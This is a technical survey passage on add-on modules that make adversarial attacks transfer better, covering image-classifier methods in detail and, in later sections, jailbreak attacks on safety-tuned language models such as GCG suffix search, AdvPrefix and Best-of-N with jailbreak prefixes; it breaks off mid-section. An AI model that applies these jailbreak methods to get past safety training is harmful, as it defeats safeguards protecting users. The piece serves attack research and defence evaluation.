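# Add-on modules for adversarial attacks, and whether their gains carry over to other models

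## What an add-on attack module is

An add-on attack module is a component that researchers add to an existing adversarial attack to make it stronger, without changing the rest of the attack or the target model. The practice began with attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers have since extended it to language models, where the attacker changes the text of a request to get an answer the model was trained not to give.

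### Adversarial examples, source models and target models

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Classifiers err far more often on adversarial examples than on images with random noise, even when the noise is a much larger change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls these modifications worst-case perturbations and reports that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

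What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture, its parameters and the gradients that show how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker has at most the outputs. Some black-box attackers query the model repeatedly and learn from its scores or labels. Others never query it while preparing the attack, but make the adversarial example on a model they have (the source model) and then try it on the model they want to fool (the target model). Many papers call these the "surrogate" and the "victim". Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, which for a classifier is the share of adversarial images that it mislabels.

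*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave early evidence that adversarial examples made on one model can work on another. A relatively large fraction of the examples made on one network also worked on networks trained from scratch with a different number of layers or different initial weights, and even on networks trained on a separate set of images.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

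Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label; in the most common version it is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image, within a fixed budget $\epsilon$:

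$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

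Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so attackers follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step: it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Kurakin and colleagues cut this one large step into many small ones. Their method, now usually called the iterative fast gradient sign method or I-FGSM, starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

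$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}$$

In each round, the attacker runs the current image through the source model, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel by the small step $\alpha$. Clipping then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per round and used twenty rounds for a budget of 16. Ten rounds of 1.6 are now common, which takes a pixel pushed the same way every time exactly to the edge of the budget. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) notes that the procedure is called projected gradient descent when it starts from a random point.

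I-FGSM is very good at fooling the model it runs on but poor at fooling others. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on three other normally trained networks. I-FGSM succeeded in 100% of cases on Inception v3, but in only 22.8%, 19.9% and 16.2% on the others. The simpler one-step method succeeded in only 72.3% of cases on Inception v3, but in between 25% and 28% on the others. I-FGSM's extra rounds had made the images less effective against every network except Inception v3. Dong and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that learns its training data too closely. Most image modules are meant to close this gap, and they are still usually added to I-FGSM, which *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes as a common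 base for transfer attacks.

### Safety tuning and jailbreaks

An attack on a language model tries to push it away from refusal, because a model that produces text has no correct label to push it away from. Developers commonly put a model through safety tuning before release, which is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They may show it examples of good answers, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or use reinforcement learning. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describes the usual pair as a preferred answer that refuses in plain language and a rejected answer that completes the harmful request. The tuning is meant to make the model put most of its probability on refusing whenever the request is malicious.

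A jailbreak is an attack that gets past this training and makes the model produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. The distinction between white-box and black-box access applies to jailbreaks too. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal states, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates that make a harmful request look innocent. Others are found by automated search, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) treats these as more advanced.

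The search is again an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a piece of text that a compliant answer would contain and looks for a prompt that makes this text as probable as possible. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) writes this as minimising a loss. The problem has the same form as the targeted image attack, but following the gradient is much less straightforward because an attacker can't change a word by a fraction, as they can a pixel's brightness. Most white-box work starts from a base attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to suggest replacements for pieces of text and then tries them out. *FlashRT* (2026) calls GCG a foundational building block for many later methods.

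### Three conditions

A component counts as an add-on module here if it meets three conditions:

1. It changes one part of an attack and leaves the other parts alone.
2. It works with more than one base attack.
3. It requires no retraining, either of the attack or of the target model.

The formula for I-FGSM has four parts that one can change: the image that goes into the network, the loss, the way the network passes gradients back, and the rule that turns gradients into steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six classes, four of which correspond to these parts. The other two, attacks on several source models and trained generators, are harder to match to them.

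The input transpose is a clear example. The attacker swaps the rows and columns of the image before each gradient computation and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) reports trials with most of the mainstream transfer attacks. With a single source model, the success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 26.5 at best. The paper also reports improvements of "up to 803%", but this figure is relative, and relative improvements become very large when the base attack rarely succeeds. For example, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 9% is a gain of eight percentage points but a relative improvement of 800%.

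### Hard cases

Admix (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) is an image module that computes gradients on copies of the image into which a small portion of a picture from another category has been blended. The paper presents it as compatible with any gradient-based attack and any other input transformation except a scaling method that Admix already contains as a special case. However, the main comparisons apply all the transformations to a single base attack, I-FGSM with momentum (a running average of past gradients). Admix did well in these comparisons, including when combined with other modules, which is evidence that it works with other components. The idea that it would also help a different kind of base attack is reasonable but remains a conjecture.

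It is unclear how different two base attacks must be to count as separate tests of a module. I-FGSM with momentum becomes plain I-FGSM when the weight on past gradients is zero, so a module that works with both has only been shown to work with two closely related attacks. The same problem arises for language models. *FlashRT* proposes a way to reduce the compute and memory that attacks use, and claims compatibility with many variants of GCG. Because those variants share a core, success with five of them is weaker evidence of generality than success with two attacks that search in unrelated ways.

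A fixed prompt template fails the definition for a simpler reason. If it works without a base attack, it isn't added to anything. It is an attack in its own right, and can only be compared with the bare request. But the same template can also be an add-on to another attack. The base attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tries many randomly altered versions of a request until one gets through. The paper combined this attack with fixed prefixes that were already jailbreaks by themselves. The combination succeeded more often than the random variation alone, with far fewer attempts.

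It would be a mistake to read the whole of such an improvement as the prefix making the base attack better. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a prefix alone succeeds on 40% of requests and the base attack alone on 50%. If the two merely succeed independently of each other, at least one of them will work on 70%. That is 20 points above the base attack, with no interaction whatever. To tell help from mere company one needs the prefix's own rate as well. (The researchers also looked for an effective prefix for each model separately, so the component was not one they could lift from one target and drop unchanged onto the next.)

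Using several source models together meets all three conditions on paper. Dong and colleagues average the outputs of a set of networks just before they are converted to probabilities, then run the ordinary attack on the average, with no retraining or other changes. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum I-FGSM reached an average success rate of 38.3% with one source network and 66.8% with four. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the average includes the source networks themselves, on which the attack nearly always works. Over the nine listed targets other than those four networks, the average still rises substantially, from 27.7% to 52.2%.

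An attacker with four source networks has more information about how networks err than an attacker with one, and any attack might benefit from that. Tests of a module should therefore hold the number of source models fixed, along with the perturbation budget. If an attack gains a module and three extra networks at the same time, the results don't show how much the module contributed.

Trained generators are not add-on modules under the definition used here. A generator is a network trained to produce adversarial images directly, without the round-by-round search, so it has no base attack to strengthen. It also requires the training that a module is meant to avoid. *AIM* (2025) introduces a "plug-and-play" component for generators, which feeds in a second image to guide the output. This component is not an add-on module either, because it is part of the generator's training objective and using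 it means training the generator again.

*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes a case that is harder to classify, a trained transformation that takes finished adversarial images from an existing attack and changes the perturbation so that it transfers better. The transformation needs training, but it requires no retraining of the attack or the target. It counts as an add-on module if it works on images from more than one attack.

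### Why researchers build modules, and why their claims need checking

The first attraction of add-on modules is that they make attacks easy to compare. If two attacks differ in one component, and the source model, the budget and the number of rounds are the same, a difference in success must come from that component. Researchers can also combine modules and remove them one at a time. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) does this with two components added to a heavily modified attack. Together they raised success on other models to 81.7%, but the paper also reports a loss of performance on the source model and on normally trained targets, which a single figure for the finished attack would have hidden.

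Modules also make tests of defences harder. A defence may hold against plain I-FGSM only because I-FGSM is weak. Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 and tried them on a version of that network hardened by training on adversarial examples from several other models. Plain I-FGSM succeeded 7.5% of the time, and adding momentum raised this to 15.1%. Testing only with plain I-FGSM would therefore have underestimated the risk by about half. Work on defences now recognises this problem. *MAPE* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes the simplest transfer attacks from stronger ones that add transformations or better-tuned gradients.

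Papers often claim that their module works with any attack, since a module is more useful the more attacks it fits. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks* (Wei and Zhao, 2023) describes a method that hides the patches of an image on which only the source model relies, and states that it can be integrated with existing methods to improve transfer further. Its abstract reports an average success rate of 93.01% against seven defences, but that result combines the mask with other methods and several source models, so it does not show how much the mask contributed. When Wang and colleagues added the mask to momentum I-FGSM with a single source network, the average success rate rose from 38.3% to 39.7%. In the same benchmark, adding an alignment network meant to focus the source model on the critical regions of an image gave an average of 38.2%, slightly lower than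 the attack without it.

Other claims hold up better. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) injects random noise into the source model's intermediate layers and reports that this strengthens existing gradient attacks without extra computation. In the benchmark, the module reached 49.2%, a gain of 10.9 points. How much a module helps depends on the attack it is added to. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 26.22% over input transformations but only 5.57% over attacks that already combine several methods.

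The benchmark uses only one base attack for most classes of module and does not test combinations across classes. It can therefore show that a module does little in a standard setting, but not that the module works with many attacks. Its result for the patch mask applies only to the one pairing it tested.

The computing time an add-on requires also matters. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) replace the objective of existing jailbreak attacks on language models. The standard objective pushes every model towards the same agreeable opening, while theirs selects openings suited to the particular model. They write that this improves existing attacks "for free". In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), another group ran AdvPrefix's published code for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and found that selecting the openings took about five minutes per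 request on two high-end H100 processors. For a hundred requests, that is over eight hours before the attack itself begins. The group also found that its own objective did better, especially against a defended version of the model, though it had an interest in that result that it did not have in the timing.

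## How modules strengthen attacks on image classifiers

I-FGSM's near-perfect success on its source model rarely carries over to other networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, its success rate fell from 99.6% on a ResNet-50 to between 7.5% and 36.5% on seven other normally trained networks. Because the attacker knows the source model's gradient exactly, the attack can raise the loss on that model very high, but most of that increase does not transfer to another network.

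Much of the work on modules starts from an analogy between making an adversarial image and training a network. Wang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Admix, credit this analogy to Lin and colleagues. The image's pixels correspond to the network's weights, and success on other models corresponds to accuracy on data the network never saw. Methods that keep a network from overfitting may therefore also help an adversarial image fool other models. Engineers already used several such methods to train networks: optimisers that take past steps into account, altered copies of the training data, and a preference for solutions around which the loss surface is flat. Each of these has become a family of modules. The analogy alone does not prove that a module will work, and some modules, such as those that alter the backward pass, have little to do with it.

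All the modules below need the source model's gradients, and some also need its internal layers. They need nothing from the target model. Most of the experiments use the common perturbation budget of 16, with ten steps of size 1.6.

### The update rule: momentum, Nesterov and variance tuning

With the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, the attacker follows a running sum $g$ of all the gradients so far instead of the latest gradient alone:

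$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The number $\mu$ is the decay factor, usually 1, and the term under the fraction is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

In a two-pixel example, the first gradient is (3, 1). The attacker divides it by the sum of its absolute values, 4, to get (0.75, 0.25), and raises both pixels. The second gradient, (−1, 3), becomes (−0.25, 0.75) in the same way. Plain I-FGSM would now lower the first pixel, undoing the previous step. With momentum, the attacker adds the two scaled gradients to get (0.5, 1.0) and raises both pixels again. After two steps of 1.6, the first pixel is 3.2 above its starting value, whereas plain I-FGSM would have returned it to that value.

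Momentum delays a reversal but doesn't prevent it. If every later gradient were again (−1, 3), the first entry of the sum would fall to 0.25, then 0, then −0.25. The pixel would reverse direction in the fifth round, halfway through a ten-round attack. The division matters too, because gradients can differ greatly in size between rounds. If the second gradient had been (−10, 30), the undivided sum would have been (−7, 31) and the first pixel would have reversed immediately. Divided by 40, that gradient is the same (−0.25, 0.75) as before. The method computes one gradient per round, as plain I-FGSM does, and needs memory for one extra array.

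Nesterov's method, a refinement of momentum, computes the gradient at a point ahead of the current image. The attacker replaces $x_t$ inside the gradient with $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$, which lies in the direction of the accumulated sum. In the example, the attacker would take the second gradient at an image whose pixels are 1.2 and 0.4 higher than the current ones. If the slope of the loss is about to change, the attack adjusts one round earlier. The method still computes one gradient per round.

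Variance tuning alters the gradient before it enters the sum. The attacker draws random images from a neighbourhood of the current one, averages their gradients, and records how far this average lies from the gradient at the current image:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\big] - \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$$

The attacker then adds $V$ to the ordinary gradient and applies momentum as before. Despite its name, $V$ is a difference of gradients, not a statistical variance. In the formula in Wang and colleagues' 2026 review, both terms refer to the same image, so the single gradient cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the correction as carried over from the previous round, so the single gradient cancels only roughly. In both versions, the neighbourhood average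 largely replaces the gradient at one point, which reduces the influence of an unusual gradient.

Ge and colleagues use 20 samples and a neighbourhood of 1.5 times the budget. A sampled pixel may therefore differ from the current image by up to 24 levels, although the finished adversarial image may differ from the original by at most 16. With 20 samples, variance tuning computes 21 gradients per round instead of one. The 2026 review describes it as applicable to any gradient-based attack and gives the version with momentum as its example.

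### The input: resizing, translation, scaling and Admix

An attacker can also vary the image instead of the update rule. At each step, the attacker alters the image, passes the altered version through the source model, and backpropagates the gradient to the original pixels. This favors perturbations that raise the loss on many slightly different versions of the image over patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

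The first module was random resizing. In the usual settings, as described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 330 with a probability of one half, then pads the enlarged image to 330. The attacker makes a new random draw in each round and computes only one gradient per round.

Translation approximates the average of the gradients over many shifted copies of the image, without computing a separate gradient for each copy. If the network responds to a slightly shifted image much as it does to the original, then the gradient for the shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging shifted copies of one gradient is the same as blurring it, so the attacker computes one gradient and smooths it with a small filter, seven pixels by seven in the Admix experiments.

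The blur helps against some targets much more than others. In those experiments, with Inception v3 as the source model, resizing reached 64.3% on Inception v4, while translation reached only 48.8%. Against a version of Inception v3 hardened by adversarial training, translation did better, with 24.8% to resizing's 19.9%. Testing on only one of these targets would therefore give the wrong ranking for the other.

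Scaling changes an image's brightness but not its geometry. The attacker divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, computes a gradient for each of the five copies, and averages the gradients. The method relies on Lin and colleagues' observation that networks respond similarly to these copies. According to Wang and colleagues, Lin's group also found that combining scaling with translation and resizing improved transfer further.

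For Admix, the attacker picks $m_2$ images $x'$ from other categories, blends a fraction $\eta$ of each into the current image, and then makes $m_1$ scaled copies of every blend:

$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{m_1 m_2} \sum_{x'} \sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1} \nabla_{x_t} L\big(f(\gamma_i (x_t + \eta\, x')), y\big), \qquad \gamma_i = 1/2^i$$

With the paper's settings ($\eta = 0.2$, $m_1 = 5$, $m_2 = 3$), a pixel of value 100 blended with one of value 50 becomes 110, and its values in the copies are 110, 55, 27.5 and so on. The label $y$ stays that of the original image. Each round computes $m_1 \times m_2 = 15$ gradients.

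Admix grew out of a failed attempt to use mixup, a common training technique that blends two images equally and blends their labels too. When Wang and colleagues used mixup in an attack on Inception v3, success on that model dropped from 100% to 71.8%, while success on Inception v4 rose only from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suspected that the second image took up too much of the blend and that its label pulled the gradient in a wrong direction. Separate trials supported both suspicions, as mixup did better without the blended label, and keeping the original image dominant did better still. They also propose that blending moves the image towards the decision boundary, where gradients are more accurate, but their evidence for this is weaker. Replacing blending with pasted patches gave worse results than Admix, but pasting differs from blending in several ways besides distance to the boundary, and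 they report no measurement of that distance.

Admix contains the scaling method as a special case, so comparing the two shows what the added pictures contribute. On Inception v4, with Inception v3 as the source model, resizing alone reached 64.3%, resizing with scaling 85.0%, and resizing with Admix 90.5%. The scaled copies therefore account for 20.7 points of the 26.2-point gain, and the added pictures for 5.5. However, the added pictures also raise the number of gradients per round from five to fifteen, and the comparison does not show how scaling would have done with fifteen.

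Using more than three pictures per round tended to reduce transfer to normally trained networks, while transfer to hardened ones kept rising. Wang and colleagues chose three to balance the attack's strength against the computation it needs.

### The backward pass: Skip Gradient Method and linear backpropagation

The modules described so far use the gradients that standard backpropagation produces in the source model. Other modules modify the backward pass itself. They leave the forward pass unchanged, so the network's predictions stay the same.

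The Skip Gradient Method uses a feature of residual networks, the family to which ResNet belongs. Each block in such a network computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + r_{i+1}(z_i)$. The input goes through a group of layers $r$, called the residual module, and also travels past it unchanged along a skip connection. By the chain rule, each block multiplies the gradient by $1 + \partial r_{i+1}/\partial z_i$, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The attacker shrinks the other term by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

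$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_K} \prod_{i=0}^{K-1} \Big(1 + \gamma\, \frac{\partial r_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\Big) \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route through the network, and the term for a route through $k$ residual modules is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a route through three modules keeps an eighth of its weight, while the route that skips every module keeps all of it. This can change the direction of a step. If the residual modules in two blocks have derivatives of 1 and −1.5, the true product is (1 + 1)(1 − 1.5) = −1, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it becomes (1 + 0.5)(1 − 0.75) = 0.375. Since the attack uses only the sign, the pixel moves the other way.

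Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) motivate the method with a small experiment in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, the long version of a paper first published in 2020. They made adversarial images from 5,000 photographs on a ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG19, which has no skip connections. With the full gradient, the success rate was 52.52%. Cutting off the gradient through the last two residual modules raised it to 62.10%. Sending all of the gradient through the skip connections lowered the success rate, because too little information about the image was left. The method therefore uses a factor that weakens the gradient through the residual modules without cutting it off.

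The method adds no gradient computations, only a multiplication by $\gamma$, which takes almost no time. But the attacker needs access to the source model's internals, and the model must contain paths of different lengths, which a plain chain of layers does not. The long version extends the method to vision transformers, whose blocks contain two skip connections each, and to Inception networks, whose parallel branches contain different numbers of layers. Wang and colleagues say the skip method can be used with any existing gradient-based attack, and they report experiments on 35 attacks.

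Linear backpropagation changes a different part of the gradient's path back through the network. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. On the way back, a unit that produced zero blocks the gradient, so the gradient leaves out any effect a pixel could have had through that unit. The attacker instead lets the gradient through as if the unit weren't there. In residual networks, this needs an extra scaling factor to keep the size of the result in proportion. The attacker again computes one gradient per round and needs access to the source model's layers. A later, related method, which the 2026 review also lists among the model-related attacks, replaces the ReLU's abrupt derivative with a smooth one.

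With both methods, the attacker deliberately follows an altered gradient instead of the true gradient of the source model's loss. The methods are useful to the extent that the altered gradient approximates other networks' gradients better than the true one does.

### The objective: the Intermediate Level Attack

The usual loss depends only on the network's final output. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a loss based on a layer in the middle of the network. The method starts with a finished adversarial image and uses it to guide the new attack.

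Let $F_l(x)$ be the output of layer $l$. The attacker first runs a base attack and gets an adversarial image $x'$. The difference $\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$ records how the attack disturbed that layer. The attacker then returns to the clean image and starts afresh, looking for an image $x''$ whose own disturbance $\Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$ has the largest possible dot product with the recorded one:

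$$\max_{x''}\; \Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

Suppose the hint is (2, 1). An image that reproduces it exactly scores 5. One that disturbs the layer by (6, 0) scores 12, so the attacker prefers it even though its direction is slightly different. One that disturbs the layer by (−1, 5) scores only 3. The attacker can therefore give up some fidelity to the hint in exchange for a much larger disturbance. This trade isn't available in pixel space, where the budget caps the size of the change, but the network's layers have no such cap, and perturbations of the same visible size can disturb a layer a little or a great deal.

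The attacker must choose the layer without looking at the target, and Huang and colleagues found a rule for this that uses only the source model. They ran the attack on each layer in turn, plotted how much it amplified the disturbance throughout the network, and picked the last layer at which the plot still showed a peak. For three of their four source models, this layer worked best against every other network. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, another layer did better, by roughly a point or less with momentum as the base attack.

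To keep the amount of computing equal, they ran the base attack alone for twenty rounds, and the combined method for ten rounds of the base attack and ten of the intermediate-level step. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a much smaller limit on pixel changes, about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. They reported the target's remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. With ResNet18 as the source model, I-FGSM left DenseNet121 with an accuracy of 45.8%, and adding the intermediate-level step reduced this to 27.7%. With momentum I-FGSM, the step reduced accuracy from 35.1% to 30.4%. The step also strengthened less closely related base attacks. With DeepFool, which moves towards the nearest decision boundary, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 43.8%. The step also worked with the single-step attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, I-FGSM with random resizing, and an attack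 that disturbs all layers together.

Momentum improved I-FGSM on its own but weakened the combination of I-FGSM and the step, leaving 30.4% accuracy rather than 27.7%. The same is true of all twelve pairs of different source and target networks in the paper. Two modules that each help a base attack can therefore do worse together than one of them alone. This may be because the step needs only a direction from the base attack, and a stronger attack doesn't necessarily supply a better one, but the paper doesn't test this.

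### Flat regions: PGN

Networks whose weights lie in a flat region of the loss surface often do better on new data than networks in a sharp one. Ge and colleagues carried the idea over to images. An adversarial image on a narrow peak of the source model's loss may lose its effect when the surface shifts a little, as it does from one network to another. On a broad plateau the same shift matters less. Their method, penalising gradient norm or PGN, maximises the loss minus a penalty for steepness, at a point $x'$ drawn at random near the current image:

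$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\, \|\nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)\|_2$$

To follow this objective uphill, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient's length, which involves the matrix of second derivatives $H$. Writing $g$ for the gradient at $x'$ and $v = -g/\|g\|_2$ for the direction straight downhill, the gradient of the whole expression is $g + \lambda H v$. For an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, $H$ is enormous. But the product $Hv$ only describes how the gradient changes along $v$, and the attacker can estimate that by taking a short step of length $\alpha$ downhill and computing the gradient again. Call the new gradient $g^*$. Then $Hv \approx (g^* - g)/\alpha$, and with $\delta = \lambda/\alpha$ the expression becomes

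$$(1 - \delta)\, g + \delta\, g^*$$

So the penalty reduces to a weighted average of two ordinary gradients. Ge and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.5, which weights them equally. On 1,000 images, I-FGSM alone took 52 seconds, compared with 470 seconds with the exact second derivatives and 96 seconds with the approximation. On Inception v4, I-FGSM alone succeeded 27.8% of the time, the exact version 39.2% and the approximation 37.9%.

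The full method repeats this at twenty random points per round, which takes forty gradients, then averages the results and passes the average to the momentum rule. The points can be up to 48 pixel levels away, three times the perturbation budget.

Most of PGN's improvement appears to come from averaging over twenty random neighbours, which it shares with variance tuning, rather than from its flatness penalty. The evidence comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix that was meant to choose a step size. When the researchers shrank the downhill step to almost nothing, the two gradients nearly coincided and the penalty all but vanished. Success on Inception v4 fell from 91.6% to 85.3%, still well above the 51.0% that momentum I-FGSM alone had reached in the paper's main comparison. Averaging may itself favour flat regions, so the result doesn't refute the idea behind the method, but the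 penalty contributes less than the method's name suggests. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory connecting flatness to transfer.

An attack can average over neighbouring networks as well as neighbouring images. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) add random noise to both the source model's weights and its input. With $M$ noisy copies of the model and $S$ noisy inputs, each step raises the average of $M \times S$ losses. The input noise is meant to account for differences in how models preprocess the same picture. In a test with a ResNet-50 as the source model, ten targets and half the usual budget, adding noise to both raised average success by 17.05% over adding it to the weights alone. This version needs the source model's weights but no training, so it fits the definition of a module. Li and colleagues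 get stronger results by first fine-tuning the source model, but the definition excludes that version because the attacker has to train part of the attack.

### What the modules cost

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues complain that many recent attacks achieve their transfer by computing extra gradients, and they ask researchers to report the added computation. The table gives the number of gradients per round at the settings described above. The last column lists combinations tested in the works discussed here, whether or not the module's inventors ran the tests.

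| Module | Access to the source model | Gradients per round | Combined with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Pixel gradients | 1 | I-FGSM and nearly all modules below |
| Nesterov | Pixel gradients | 1 | Momentum, PGN |
| Variance tuning | Pixel gradients | 21 | Momentum, PGN |
| Resizing | Pixel gradients | 1 | Momentum, scaling, Admix, Intermediate Level Attack, PGN |
| Translation | Pixel gradients | 1, then a blur | Momentum, scaling, Admix, PGN |
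| Scaling | Pixel gradients | 5 | Momentum, resizing, translation, PGN |
| Admix | Pixel gradients | 15 | Momentum, resizing, translation, PGN |
| Skip Gradient Method | Internal layers | 1 | Momentum, PGN |
| Linear backpropagation | Internal layers | 1 | Momentum |
| Intermediate Level Attack | Internal layers | 1, after a base attack | Seven base attacks |
| PGN | Pixel gradients | 40 | Twelve base attacks and modules |

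Over ten rounds, PGN computes 400 gradients for each image, while plain I-FGSM computes ten. This hardly matters to an attacker with a good graphics card and a few images, but it matters when comparing attacks, because a module that triples the gradients has more chances to find a good direction, whatever the merit of its idea. More computing doesn't guarantee more transfer, however. Reverse adversarial perturbation, an earlier flat-region attack, first finds the nearby change that most lowers the loss and then raises the loss there. Its success rate on Inception v4 was 84.5%, compared with 90.6% for PGN, and it took 207 seconds for a batch of ten images, compared with 30 for PGN.

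### Testing a plug-and-play claim

Ge and colleagues state that PGN combines seamlessly with other attacks, and they tested this more widely than is usual. The first eleven of their twelve combinations use Inception v3 as the source model and the same six targets, three normally trained and three hardened by adversarial training. The paper's averages for these combinations also include the source model, on which every attack almost always succeeds. The figures below exclude it, so they are lower than the published ones, but the gains are larger. Two of the attacks they combine with PGN are new to this report. Spectrum simulation randomly alters the image's frequencies, and enhanced momentum averages gradients at eleven points along the previous direction.

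| Base attack (all with momentum, except I-FGSM) | Alone (%) | With PGN (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 47.0 | 81.4 | 34.4 |
| Translation | 37.9 | 78.0 | 40.1 |
| Scaling | 50.0 | 79.8 | 29.8 |
| Admix | 55.2 | 80.9 | 25.6 |
| Spectrum simulation | 66.7 | 74.4 | 7.8 |
| I-FGSM* | 17.4 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| Momentum* | 33.9 | 37.7 | 3.8 |
| Nesterov* | 39.4 | 43.4 | 4.0 |
| Variance tuning* | 53.1 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
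| Enhanced momentum* | 52.2 | 54.7 | 2.5 |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation* | 63.6 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

*PGN without its random sampling. Gains come from the unrounded averages.

Every gain is positive, which supports the claim, but the upper and lower halves of the table test different versions of the module. For the input transformations, the researchers added the whole of PGN, including its twenty random neighbours. For the other attacks, they left out the sampling and added only the average of two gradients. The gains are between 8 and 40 points with the full version and between 2.5 and 6 with the reduced one. This difference can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the attacks PGN was added to also differ, but it is consistent with the step-size experiment.

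The large gains also depend on which component counts as the addition. PGN alone averaged 72.8% over these six targets. Adding resizing to PGN raises the average by 8.6 points, while adding PGN to resizing raises it by 34.4. Adding spectrum simulation to PGN raises it by only 1.6 points, and adding translation raises it by 5.2. The gain from translation came entirely from the hardened targets. On the three normally trained targets, PGN with translation did worse than PGN alone (87.6% against 90.6% on Inception v4, for instance).

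The twelfth combination used the Skip Gradient Method, with a ResNet-18 as the source model and seven targets. Adding the method, which changes the backward pass, raised momentum I-FGSM from an average of 47.0% to 54.8% and PGN from 67.3% to 68.6%. The gain was 7.8 points for the weaker attack and 1.3 for the stronger one.

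## How the idea was carried over to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change text slightly, as they can with an image. They also cannot try every possible string, because there are $10^{100}$ of them with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and twenty places to fill. For any one string, there are about two million ways to change a single token.

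The perturbation budget has no close equivalent either. In the most common setting, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, called the suffix. The suffix has a fixed length but doesn't have to be inconspicuous. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that the usual suffixes are incoherent text that existing defences easily detect.

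### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Those suffixes come from GCG, the usual base attack, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. Let $q$ be the request, $s$ the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ the tokens of an opening that a compliant answer might have. The attacker looks for the suffix with the lowest loss:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y_m \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

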